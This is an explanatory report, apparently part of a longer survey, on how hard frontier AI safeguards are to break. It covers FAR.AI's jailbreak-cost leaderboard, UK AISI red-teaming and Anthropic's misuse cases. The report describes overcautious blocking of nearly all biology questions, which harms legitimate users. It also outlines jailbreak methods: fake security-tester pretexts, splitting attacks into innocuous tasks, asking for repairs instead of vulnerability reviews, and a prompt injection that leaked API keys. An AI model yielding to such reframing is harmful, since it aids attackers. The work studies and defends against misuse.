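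The team argues that these errors do not affect the comparison between companies. This is probably true for Grok and Gemini, whose miss rates were similar (the check used Grok 4.3). But it can't be confirmed for Claude and GPT, because the 200 answers checked from earlier versions of those models contained no real jailbreaks for the graders to miss.

The team also did not check whether harmful answers were correct. Earlier research found a "jailbreak tax", meaning that a jailbroken model gives worse answers than it otherwise could, and Anthropic observed the same effect when testing its classifiers. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. Even so, FAR.AI counts answers that are detailed and relevant, whereas UK AISI also compares the answers' accuracy with that of an unguarded model.

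### Working out the cost

The table's dollar figures for Grok and Gemini are averages, which the report's appendix defines as the total spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. They imply that the team spent about $5,000 on the random search against Gemini (18 jailbreaks at $278 each) and about $3,650 against Grok (63 at $58 each). The Gemini total is plausible because the first stage alone took 40,000 prompts (40 requests for each of 1,000 candidates), so $5,000 is at most 12.5 cents per prompt.

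However, an attacker needs one jailbreak, not 18, and ten variations on one idea are not ten separate weaknesses. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what it would cost to find and confirm a single jailbreak:

$$\text{cost}=\bar c\,\big[K_1+\bar s\,(K-K_1)\big]\times\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\times R$$

The first part is the cost of testing one candidate. The attacker pays *c̄* per attempt and tries each candidate on *K*₁ = 8 requests. A share *s̄* of candidates pass this screen and go on to a full test of *K* = 103 attempts. The team chose 103 because it takes about that many to reliably distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

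The second part is the number of candidates the attacker has to try. There are *n* candidates, and *w*ᵥ is the estimated chance that candidate *v* passes both the screen and the full test. The last factor, *R*, is 1 if the successful candidates all differ and larger if they resemble one another.

For example, suppose an attempt costs 3 cents and 10% of candidates pass the screen. Testing a candidate then takes 17.5 attempts on average and costs about 53 cents. If the chances of 1,000 candidates add up to 20, the attacker tests 50 of them, for about $26. If the successes are so alike that *R* is 4, the cost rises to $105.

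By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok, depending on the domain, and between $307 and $581 for Gemini. Neither range includes biology, where random search found nothing. The method ranks the companies in the same order as the simple average does, but it can change the order of the domains. The launch statement names cybersecurity as Grok's weakest domain, at a simple average of $24, but in the refined estimate it is the most expensive of Grok's four, at $206. A buyer can therefore use these figures to compare models, but should be careful about using them to decide which of a model's domains most needs protection.

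The amounts depend on several choices, such as how many requests the attacker uses for screening. In the sensitivity analysis, the estimated cost falls as the success rate required for a universal jailbreak rises, because a stricter standard takes fewer attempts to confirm. This is odd, since any attack that works on 90% of requests also meets a 60% standard, so an attacker who would settle for 60% should never have to pay more. The figures also assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, which presumably cost far more than $278 to develop.

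### What zero finds can and cannot prove

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have no average cost, because one cannot divide by zero finds. The data can still rule out some possibilities. Suppose a share *p* of all possible combinations are universal jailbreaks. The chance that 1,000 random ones include none is

$$(1-p)^{1000}\approx e^{-1000p}$$

which is 5% when *p* is 0.3%. One can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than three combinations in a thousand are universal, and that an attacker who draws at random would have to test at least 333 on average. Multiplying this by the cost of testing one candidate gives the lower bound, which Timm and colleagues put at $14,200. There is no upper bound, since the true share could be zero.

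This bound may be too high. An attacker who screens each candidate on eight requests, and rejects nearly all candidates at that stage, should pay about a thirteenth as much per candidate as one who always runs all 103 attempts. Yet the report gives the same $14,200 for both kinds of attacker, and for every model and domain where nothing was found, and the appendix does not explain why. If the figure applies to the full test, the bound for an attacker who screens first would be closer to $1,100. That is still more than any of the estimates for Grok and Gemini, but only about eleven times the lowest of them, well short of the hundredfold difference FAR.AI announced.

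Many jailbreaks could also exist even if a search finds none. If one in 10,000 combinations were universal, the full set of more than 100 million would contain over 10,000 universal jailbreaks, but a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 90% chance of missing them all.

### Why experts broke a model that passed the fixed test

UK AISI's results and FAR.AI's are therefore compatible. FAR.AI fixed its candidates in advance and left out methods that repeatedly query the target and adjust the attack to its replies, because running them for every candidate and request would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that such adaptive methods can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. Adapting attacks is part of the job for UK AISI's experts, who use refusals as clues to what triggered them and partial answers as signs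 that they are getting close.

The experts may also have had help from the developer. In an earlier collaboration on biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI its internal policy guidance on biological misuse and access to its safety monitors' reasoning, neither of which an ordinary criminal has. If the institute had similar access for GPT-5.6, outsiders would need longer than the few hours that some of its attacks took.

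The two teams may have attacked slightly different versions of GPT-5.6. UK AISI tested the model before launch, and OpenAI then mitigated the attacks UK AISI reported. FAR.AI tested the released product in the week of 13 July, a few days after OpenAI published the system card. The tasks also differed. UK AISI's jailbreaks had to keep working through long sequences of work with software tools, while FAR.AI scored written answers in a chat, with at most a few scripted follow-up messages.

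The safeguards around the model probably contributed a lot to GPT-5.6's good result. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, while its successor, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5%. OpenAI attributed the improvement to new training of the model itself. In the company's tests of GPT-5.5's biological safeguards, persistent experts could make the model itself fail, but OpenAI reported that a separate safety classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks and that the final system blocked the verified high-severity ones.

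FAR.AI's test is useful to a customer who wants to know whether a casual attacker can misuse a model, because it uses fixed attacks built from public material, which such a person is likely to try. Grok and Gemini failed it, which is enough to conclude that their safeguards were inadequate without consulting an expert. For a model that passes, the number of hours experts need to break it is more informative. FAR.AI's test found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, although UK AISI's experts had made some headway against it within days.

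### Test results at the end of 2026

Both sets of results cover models that newer ones have since replaced or joined. Gray Swan, a company that organises public attack contests and tests new models as they appear, reports in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* how often a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. The tracker's benchmarks for chemical and biological weapons cover 54 models. Three released in November 2026 had the following success rates.

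| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

A 1.4% success rate is low, but attackers can try repeatedly. If attempts were independent, about 50 would give an even chance of at least one success against GPT-6.2 Astra on chemical requests, and 12 would be enough against Gemini 4 Neon. Real attempts are not independent, and a few good attacks may account for most of the successes. In that case, an attacker who knows one of them needs far fewer tries, and an attacker who knows none may never succeed.

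Gemini's rates are only two to four times those of GPT-6.2 Astra. The two tests measure different things, so this doesn't show that Google has nearly caught up since July. Counting the attacks that work on more than 75% of requests magnifies differences between models. An attack that works on 80% of requests with one model and 70% with another counts as one universal jailbreak for the first and none for the second.

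Success rates varied more widely in Gray Swan's public contest of November 2026. Participants attacked 24 models without knowing which was which, and succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest to break.

None of the tests so far penalises a model for being unhelpful. FAR.AI's 360 requests are all harmful, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect result. Claude Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, and part of its success on this kind of test may have come from blocking legitimate users. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and acknowledges that they also interfere with harmless use.

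A newer index takes this into account. *Toward a safer future*, published by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis on 1 December 2026, combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to refusals. It draws on four public evaluations and a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common attack techniques. It covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids most disputes about which answer is right but leaves out many dual-use requests in cybersecurity.

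Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, and runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers, as an attacker would.

### A model that refused every direct request

In May 2026, FAR.AI tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) found in *Security Stress Test* that the model refused 100% of harmful requests sent unchanged, but answered nearly all of them with each of three simple attacks.

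| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for the previous version, DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 15 minutes | 100% |
| New attack using the prompt and the system prompt | About 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| New attack that also supplies the start of the answer | About 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The third attack exploits the shallowness of safety training, but the first is the most worrying because it needed no skill. Somebody had posted it on social media for the previous model, and it worked unchanged on the new one. The jailbroken model also kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding, so there was hardly any jailbreak tax.

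A test of direct requests would have ranked DeepSeek-V4-Pro alongside Claude Fable 5. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would even have ranked above Grok 4.5, which answered 15 of FAR.AI's 180 technical requests at least once when the team asked each one directly ten times. This comparison is loose because the two tests used different requests. Refusals of direct requests show whether a developer has trained a model to recognise harm, and most developers now have.

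Struppek and colleagues emphasise that no one can patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. But they ran their attacks through DeepSeek's own online service, where the company could have added a filter for a jailbreak that was already public. The result therefore reflects a lack of effort by DeepSeek as well as the limits of open weights.

The case also points to a limitation of FAR.AI's dollar figures, which measure the cost of finding a jailbreak. Once someone publishes one, the next attacker pays almost nothing. The developer of a closed model can make attacks more expensive again by blocking the published jailbreak, but breaking a downloaded model will still take someone only 15 minutes.

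### Whether the weakest model decides

FAR.AI concluded from its tests that "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". An attacker whom one model refuses will probably try another, so Claude's refusal matters less if Grok will help for $58.

FAR.AI's own work shows how easily this substitution can happen. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write harmful requests for the leaderboard. They also chose open-weight models to rate the requests because closed models often refused.

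Taken literally, however, the slogan is wrong. A small model from 2023 may have no safeguards, but it endangers no one if it cannot help with the task. An attacker wants the most capable model whose safeguards they can afford to break. Suppose three models have abilities of 90, 85 and 70 on some dangerous task. The first is too expensive to break, the second costs $278 to break, and the third is an open-weight model that anyone can use for free. The attacker gets an ability of 85. Better safeguards on the third model, the weakest, would not change that, but making the second too expensive to break would reduce it to 70.

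The launch statement's text is more carefully worded than its title and refers to the weakest collection of reachable frontier models. That version of the claim is sound and applies to the July results. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their companies' flagship models, so they were much more like the second model in the example than the third. The safeguards on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did little to stop an attacker willing to switch to Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro for tasks on which those models were about as capable.

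As a remedy, FAR.AI proposes a baseline called the Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the attacks in the test can reliably get real help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues do not present meeting the standard as proof of security, since it leaves out adaptive attacks and other kinds of harm. A model that fails it, however, is open to attacks that publicly described defences already stop elsewhere. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

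If every closed model met such a standard, an attacker without the skill or patience for adaptive methods would have to use open-weight models instead. The benefit would depend on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In July 2026 UK AISI found that the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 performed about as well in cybersecurity as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

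So good safeguards on closed models can keep the newest cyber abilities away from such attackers for around half a year. UK AISI calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer". It gives defenders time to find and fix flaws before attackers are able to find them. The delay helps more in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can fix a flaw within weeks, but society cannot prepare for a new biological weapon nearly as fast.

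Switching models also carries some risk for the attacker, because every failed attempt on a hosted service gives the company a chance to notice the account and close it. FAR.AI's statement describes this as a race between an attacker searching for a vulnerable model and the security staff who might catch them. An attacker who downloads a model avoids this risk, but the model will be several months behind the hosted ones.

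Researchers at the two organisations differ in how hopeful they are. Davies expected attackers to become more sophisticated whenever defenders made progress, and thought the field was far from being able to stop dedicated adversaries. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an author of the leaderboard report, used to be pessimistic too. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an interview from after the leaderboard's launch, describes him as now relatively optimistic that developers can contain the worst misuse if they deploy models carefully, partly because of OpenAI's and Anthropic's strong results and new ways of monitoring a model's reasoning and internal states. Two of the four companies in FAR.AI's test did not meet the condition of careful deployment in July, and nobody can enforce it on a model once people have downloaded it.

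## Recorded misuse and the problem of dual use

Tests show how much work it takes to break a model's safeguards, but not what attackers do afterwards. Most evidence of that comes from the companies whose models they used, because outsiders cannot read the conversations. Anthropic has analysed 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and has described a few cases in detail. The best known is an espionage campaign from 2025.

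### The espionage campaign of September 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) blames a Chinese state-sponsored group for using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to break into computer networks. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It detected the campaign in mid-September, spent ten days working out its extent and banning accounts, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that the country does not support hacking.

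The operators hid their purpose by telling Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing a client's defences. Their software also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. This was a jailbreak, although it did not depend on strange text or a forced opening. Claude would help with defensive testing but could not check whether the testers were genuine.

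Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in. In two examples that Anthropic breaks down, Claude worked for one to six hours and people for two to twenty minutes, with people accounting for at most about 14% of the time in either example. These figures exclude the work people did beforehand to build the software that coordinated the attack. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, called building that software the hardest part. Claude evidently did most of the labour, but the percentage is weak evidence of how much of the skill it supplied.

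Claude also made things up. It reported stolen credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Even so, Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

Outside experts complained that they could not verify much of this. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search their own systems for the same intruder. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* makes the same criticism. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those defenders, but nobody else can check the account. According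 to The Stack, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, suggested that the people raising the alarm wanted regulation that would favour them. A commercial motive is a reason to ask for better evidence, but it does not show that the campaign was invented.

Beaumont also said that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that existing products could detect them. This largely matches Anthropic's account, which describes the group's tools as overwhelmingly open source. The disagreement is about what Claude added to them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had really accelerated.

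The attribution to China rests partly on evidence that Anthropic has kept private. Klein cited similarities in infrastructure and behaviour to earlier Chinese groups, a list of targets that would interest China's Ministry of State Security, and operators who worked office hours and took weekends off. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a state group would use an American company's model when doing so was likely to get it caught, and suspected that the group wanted publicity. Her doubt seemed reasonable in 2025 but is weaker now, because Anthropic has since reported several other groups with apparent state links that took the same risk.

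### Boko Haram

The Nigerian case comes from interviews rather than company records. On 10 July 2026, Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy published a study of how the jihadist group Boko Haram uses AI. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria. The interviewees named ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and said both main factions used them for help with weapons, tactics and reviews of past attacks.

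The models answered some requests outright, and users got around refusals of others. Some questions were general or dual-use, while others concerned explosives and attack planning, which the models sometimes refused to answer. Trained members then worked around the refusal, asked outside instructors for help or switched accounts. Foreign operatives linked to Islamic State had taught selected commanders how to jailbreak models, and each faction had a specialist unit that handled the accounts and subscriptions. Most safeguard tests involve one attacker with one account, so they poorly represent an organisation like this.

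Former members said that AI had made their explosives more powerful and taught them to attack with smaller, better-coordinated units. If they are right, people probably died as a result. But Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, and does not claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. The interviewees were also receiving human instruction at the time, so they may have credited AI with improvements that came from their instructors. According to ADF Magazine, the commanders and technical specialists among them had last been involved in 2024, so their experience is weak evidence about the safeguards of 2026.

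### Russian spies, thieves and a failed rocket

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one case, an espionage group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Anthropic connects the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group linked to the Russian state. AI agents ran much of the operation, from registering web addresses to rewriting malicious software whenever a security product detected it.

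The harm is well documented for a report of this kind. The group stole hundreds of gigabytes of data, including mail from at least eight organisations and more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government authority. Anthropic says that people stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions that controlled the agents. It does not describe a jailbreak in this case or explain how often Claude refused.

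A Russian-speaking criminal described in the same report relied on stolen access. After taking about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and seeking at least $1.5 million for it, the criminal tricked an AI company's testing system into revealing its keys to several providers' models. This was a prompt injection against the company, not a jailbreak of Claude. The criminal then continued the attacks at the victim's expense and tried the same thing on about 30 AI companies in four days. The criminal's stated aim was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but the attempt failed.

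In northern Yemen, a group used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket and worked on longer-range missiles. Claude's safeguards blocked many requests but not all, because the group concealed what the software was for and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but by the time Anthropic banned it, the group had built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

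These accounts also rely on Anthropic's own claims, a complaint that The National (2026) found among social media users. The September report is easier to check than its predecessor because it publishes indicators of compromise for several groups, and because Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. But neither the indicators nor Microsoft's description confirms what Claude contributed.

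Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, none of the misuse involved Claude Fable 5 or the other Mythos-class models, which have Anthropic's strongest safeguards. Attackers used the less protected Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This may mean that the safeguards worked, or that misuse of the newer models had not yet been discovered.

### What a model adds

None of these cases shows how much AI worsened the harm. Anthropic breaks this difference, called uplift, down into the speed, scale and depth of an attack. Measuring it requires knowing what the same people would have achieved with search engines, manuals, ordinary hacking tools and models available elsewhere.

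If 14% of people complete a dangerous task with a model's help and 10% complete it without, the model has raised the success rate by four percentage points, or a factor of 1.4. Someone who looked only at the first group would credit the model with all 14 points, which is 3.5 times its actual effect.

Many alarming findings lack a comparison group. Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* describes transcripts in which chatbots explained how to obtain and spread dangerous pathogens. The scientists who shared the transcripts consider the answers dangerous, while AI companies reply that the information is not enough to cause real harm. The transcripts cannot settle this disagreement because they do not show what a reader could have found without the chatbot or would have managed in a laboratory. DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror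 attacks?* (2026) reports a study that also measures chatbots' willingness to help, suggesting that about a third might assist with a terrorist attack if asked in the right way.

The best controlled evidence comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble building a virus from genetic material. One group could use language models and the other only the internet. About four people (5.2%) in the group with models completed the core workflow, compared with about five (6.6%) in the internet-only group. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, for instance, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet-only group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

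Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots could not turn most novices into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they more than doubled novices' chances at a typical task. It also did not test experts or current models. Anthropic was confident that its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but says it can no longer give that assurance.

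The uplift attributed to a model also depends on the baseline. In one of Anthropic's biology cases, a platform serving virologists used a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse. Compared with that model, Claude would have added little by answering. But if every company compares its model only with others on the market, each can truthfully report almost no uplift while all of them together provide a great deal. A company may reasonably use that comparison when deciding whether to release a model, but a government deciding whether AI is making attacks easier needs a comparison with no AI at all.

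### Why the words of a request are a poor guide

Cybersecurity shows the difficulty of dual use most clearly, because finding a flaw in a program is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. This is partly why the June 2026 bypass of Fable 5 was hard to judge.

Bayes' rule gives the most that anyone can learn from the wording of such a request. After reading it, the odds that the sender is an attacker are

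$$\text{odds after}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{these words}\mid\text{attacker})}{P(\text{these words}\mid\text{defender})}$$

If attackers and defenders word a request identically, the developer cannot tell from the wording which of them sent it. If one sender in a thousand is an attacker, the developer must either help that attacker or refuse the 999 defenders. Asking users why they want help would not help much, since attackers can give a defender's reason, as the espionage group did.

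Openly malicious requests are still worth refusing, but Anthropic regards them as a sign that the user is not very sophisticated. Some users may not know what their work is for. The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme, Biopreparat, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research and could honestly have told a chatbot so.

An attacker can also split a project into separate tasks. Suppose that each task is only 1.5 times as likely to come from an attacker as from a defender, and that the tasks are independent evidence. One task raises the chance that the sender is an attacker from 0.1% to 0.15%, ten raise it to about 5%, and twenty to 77%. A company that reviews an account's whole history may therefore recognise an attack that no single exchange would reveal. This is roughly what happened in 2025, when the espionage group's sustained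 activity eventually exposed it. But if the attacker spreads twenty tasks over twenty accounts, the chance for each account is only 0.15%.

A Russian procurement manager in the September report asked Claude for price enquiries, tender documents and lists of suppliers. These were ordinary office tasks, so the manager hardly had to disguise the requests, but together the documents described a scheme to get around European export controls.

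Anthropic's five biology cases show the same problem among working scientists. The company withheld the scientists' names and does not claim that they intended harm. All of them had evaded its ban on use from certain countries.

| Research | What the safeguards did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing how a mosquito-borne virus spreads and evades immunity | Blocked the original grant application | Later, editing of research documents and code for the platform that evaded the blocks |
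| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help with planning and data |
| Immune evasion in relatives of smallpox | Allowed the work, which aimed to weaken the virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venom molecules for medicines | Mostly allowed it | A catalogue of toxins and a system for optimising them |
| Redesigned toxins, described mainly as therapeutic | Mostly allowed it | Design work and deliberately vague progress reports |

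Anthropic had built the classifiers to keep novices from making known weapons that could cause catastrophe, and they worked as designed. They did not cover new molecules that might become either a painkiller or a poison. A stricter filter would have stopped those projects, but also a large amount of medical research. In a 30-day review of activity connected to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

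### Training on the answer instead of the intent

A model that cannot tell who is asking can still control how much its answer reveals. OpenAI adopted this approach, called safe-completions, for GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) starts from a weakness in GPT-5's predecessor, o3. The researchers asked o3 for the same technical information about igniting fireworks material in two wordings. It answered the neutral one in full and flatly refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

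Safe-completion training has two stages. In the fine-tuning stage, a reasoning model receives a request along with OpenAI's written policy for that subject, reasons about the policy, and writes an answer. It can answer fully, give only general information, or decline and suggest something safer. A second model discards unsafe examples. OpenAI then trains GPT-5 on the reasoning and answers in the remaining examples, leaving out the policy text so that GPT-5 has to apply the policy from memory.

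The main change comes in the reinforcement learning stage. Refusal training rewards a model for correctly deciding whether to refuse. Safe-completion training instead gives each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and multiplies them:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A dual-use question might have four possible answers. A complete set of dangerous instructions has *h* = 1 and *s* = 0, so it scores 0. A curt refusal is safe but nearly useless, and scores perhaps 0.1. A sound general explanation with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 scores 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it to both. The fourth answer gives a little too much detail, with *h* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.8, but scores 0.72, more than the safe explanation. The formula therefore does not strictly put safety first. It works only if the safety score falls steeply enough when an answer gives too much detail.

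OpenAI also changed its test for when the model should refuse. The test used to be whether a user was seeking instructions for wrongdoing, and it is now whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier. Intent still matters, because the model should refuse someone who openly announces a plan to cause harm, even if the information requested is harmless.

### What OpenAI's comparison found

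Yuan and colleagues first compared two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini in a controlled experiment, where the versions differed only in their safety training. They also compared the released models o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. This second comparison is more realistic, but it does not separate the effect of safety training from the other improvements in GPT-5.

The team used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic and had a reasoning model grade four answers to each. In the controlled experiment, the new training made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left overall safety on harmless and malicious ones about the same. Safety declined slightly on malicious requests about illicit activity. GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

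Human reviewers also judged answers to 2,000 of the prompts, all on illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy or the models' names. Three to five of them assessed each pair.

| Model | Safety training | Answers rated safe | Judged more helpful than the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled experiment | Refusals | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled experiment | Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | Refusals | 85% | 32% |
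| GPT-5 Thinking | Safe-completions | 90% | 56% |

The remaining pairs were ties. Helpfulness improved greatly in both comparisons, but safety improved only modestly in the controlled experiment. Errors also became less serious. Reviewers rated a third fewer answers as clearly unsafe in the controlled experiment, and half as many for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3.

The controlled models were equally safe on 620 prompts about biological risks, but the new one scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers carried a moderate or high risk of harm in 14.7% of cases, compared with 42.7% for o3.

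On malicious prompts, the controlled model's automated helpfulness score rose by more than a point on the same scale, but this is less impressive than it looks. The scale gives a flat refusal the lowest score, 1, and a refusal with safety advice a 2, so a model could gain a point by adding advice to its refusals. The human comparisons are better evidence, although a reviewer may also prefer the more considerate of two refusals.

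### What remains unsettled

Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on ordinary traffic, not on determined attackers who adjust their prompts after each reply. The training gives attackers less reason to hide bad intent, since an innocent story should no longer get them dangerous detail. It does not stop them from confusing the model about whether its answer is dangerous. OpenAI has added classifiers in later models rather than rely on this training alone, but UK AISI still broke GPT-5.6's cybersecurity safeguards.

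Splitting a dangerous project into parts also remains a problem, because each answer may be safe by itself and still supply one of the parts. The training scores one final answer to one prompt, so the reward doesn't reflect what the same person asked last week or what another company's model has already told them.

Safe-completions also suit explanations better than actions. A model can explain in general terms how attackers break into a network, but an agent working on that network either tries to get past a security control or does not. Most of what Claude did for the espionage group was of this second kind. Whether those actions were acceptable depended on the network owner's consent, which the output does not show. Professional security testers also need the working details that safe-completions leave out.

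Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only through programmes for trusted users. Attackers have already used tactics that could get around identity checks. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political organisations using only stolen keys, so the activity appeared to come from legitimate customers. Anthropic banned the operators of the virologists' platform in May 2026, but they regained access within days and were soon using new identities.

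## The order that took Claude Fable 5 offline

Anthropic had already tried to reserve its models' most advanced cyber abilities for trusted users. On 9 June 2026, it released one underlying model in two versions. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards, and gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations look for flaws in their own software. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to keep both versions from foreign nationals, and that evening the company switched them off for every customer. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

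The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The government and Anthropic disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was, and about what they had said to each other before the order.

### How Amazon's findings reached the White House

Officials were uneasy about Anthropic before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. The Washington Post reported that Anthropic later added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off that company's access when the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that the administration had first threatened export controls over this case,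 around the start of June, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had acted without any such threat. Anthropic and the government were also in court over the Pentagon's March decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and has put at least $13 billion into the company. Amazon researchers tested Fable 5 in the days after the launch, found the bypass and told Anthropic. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass, but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

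Herrera and Nolan heard this version from two people familiar with Amazon. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said instead that Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) adds that at least five other companies also called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning. The Axios article does not name the companies or describe what they had found, so their calls add little to the evidence against Fable 5.

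On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. The government also checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency (NSA), and officials felt they had "proof". They then held three calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. President Trump personally authorised the restriction, according to Quartz (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm, and by about 10 pm users had lost access to Fable 5.

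### What the researchers had found

Amazon declined to discuss its report in public, so outsiders know it mainly from people to whom Anthropic or Amazon described it. One outside expert, Katie Moussouris, read it in full after Anthropic gave her a copy. She founded Luta Security and created Microsoft's first bug bounty programme. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers collected open-source code with publicly catalogued flaws and wrote new code with flaws planted in it. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus to review the code for security problems. Fable 5 declined, but it complied when they asked for repairs instead. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair has worked.

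Anthropic describes the same result a little differently. It acknowledges that the technique led Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, known as a proof of concept. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told Axios that this was apparently what had alarmed the White House (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026). David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, went much further and said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon".

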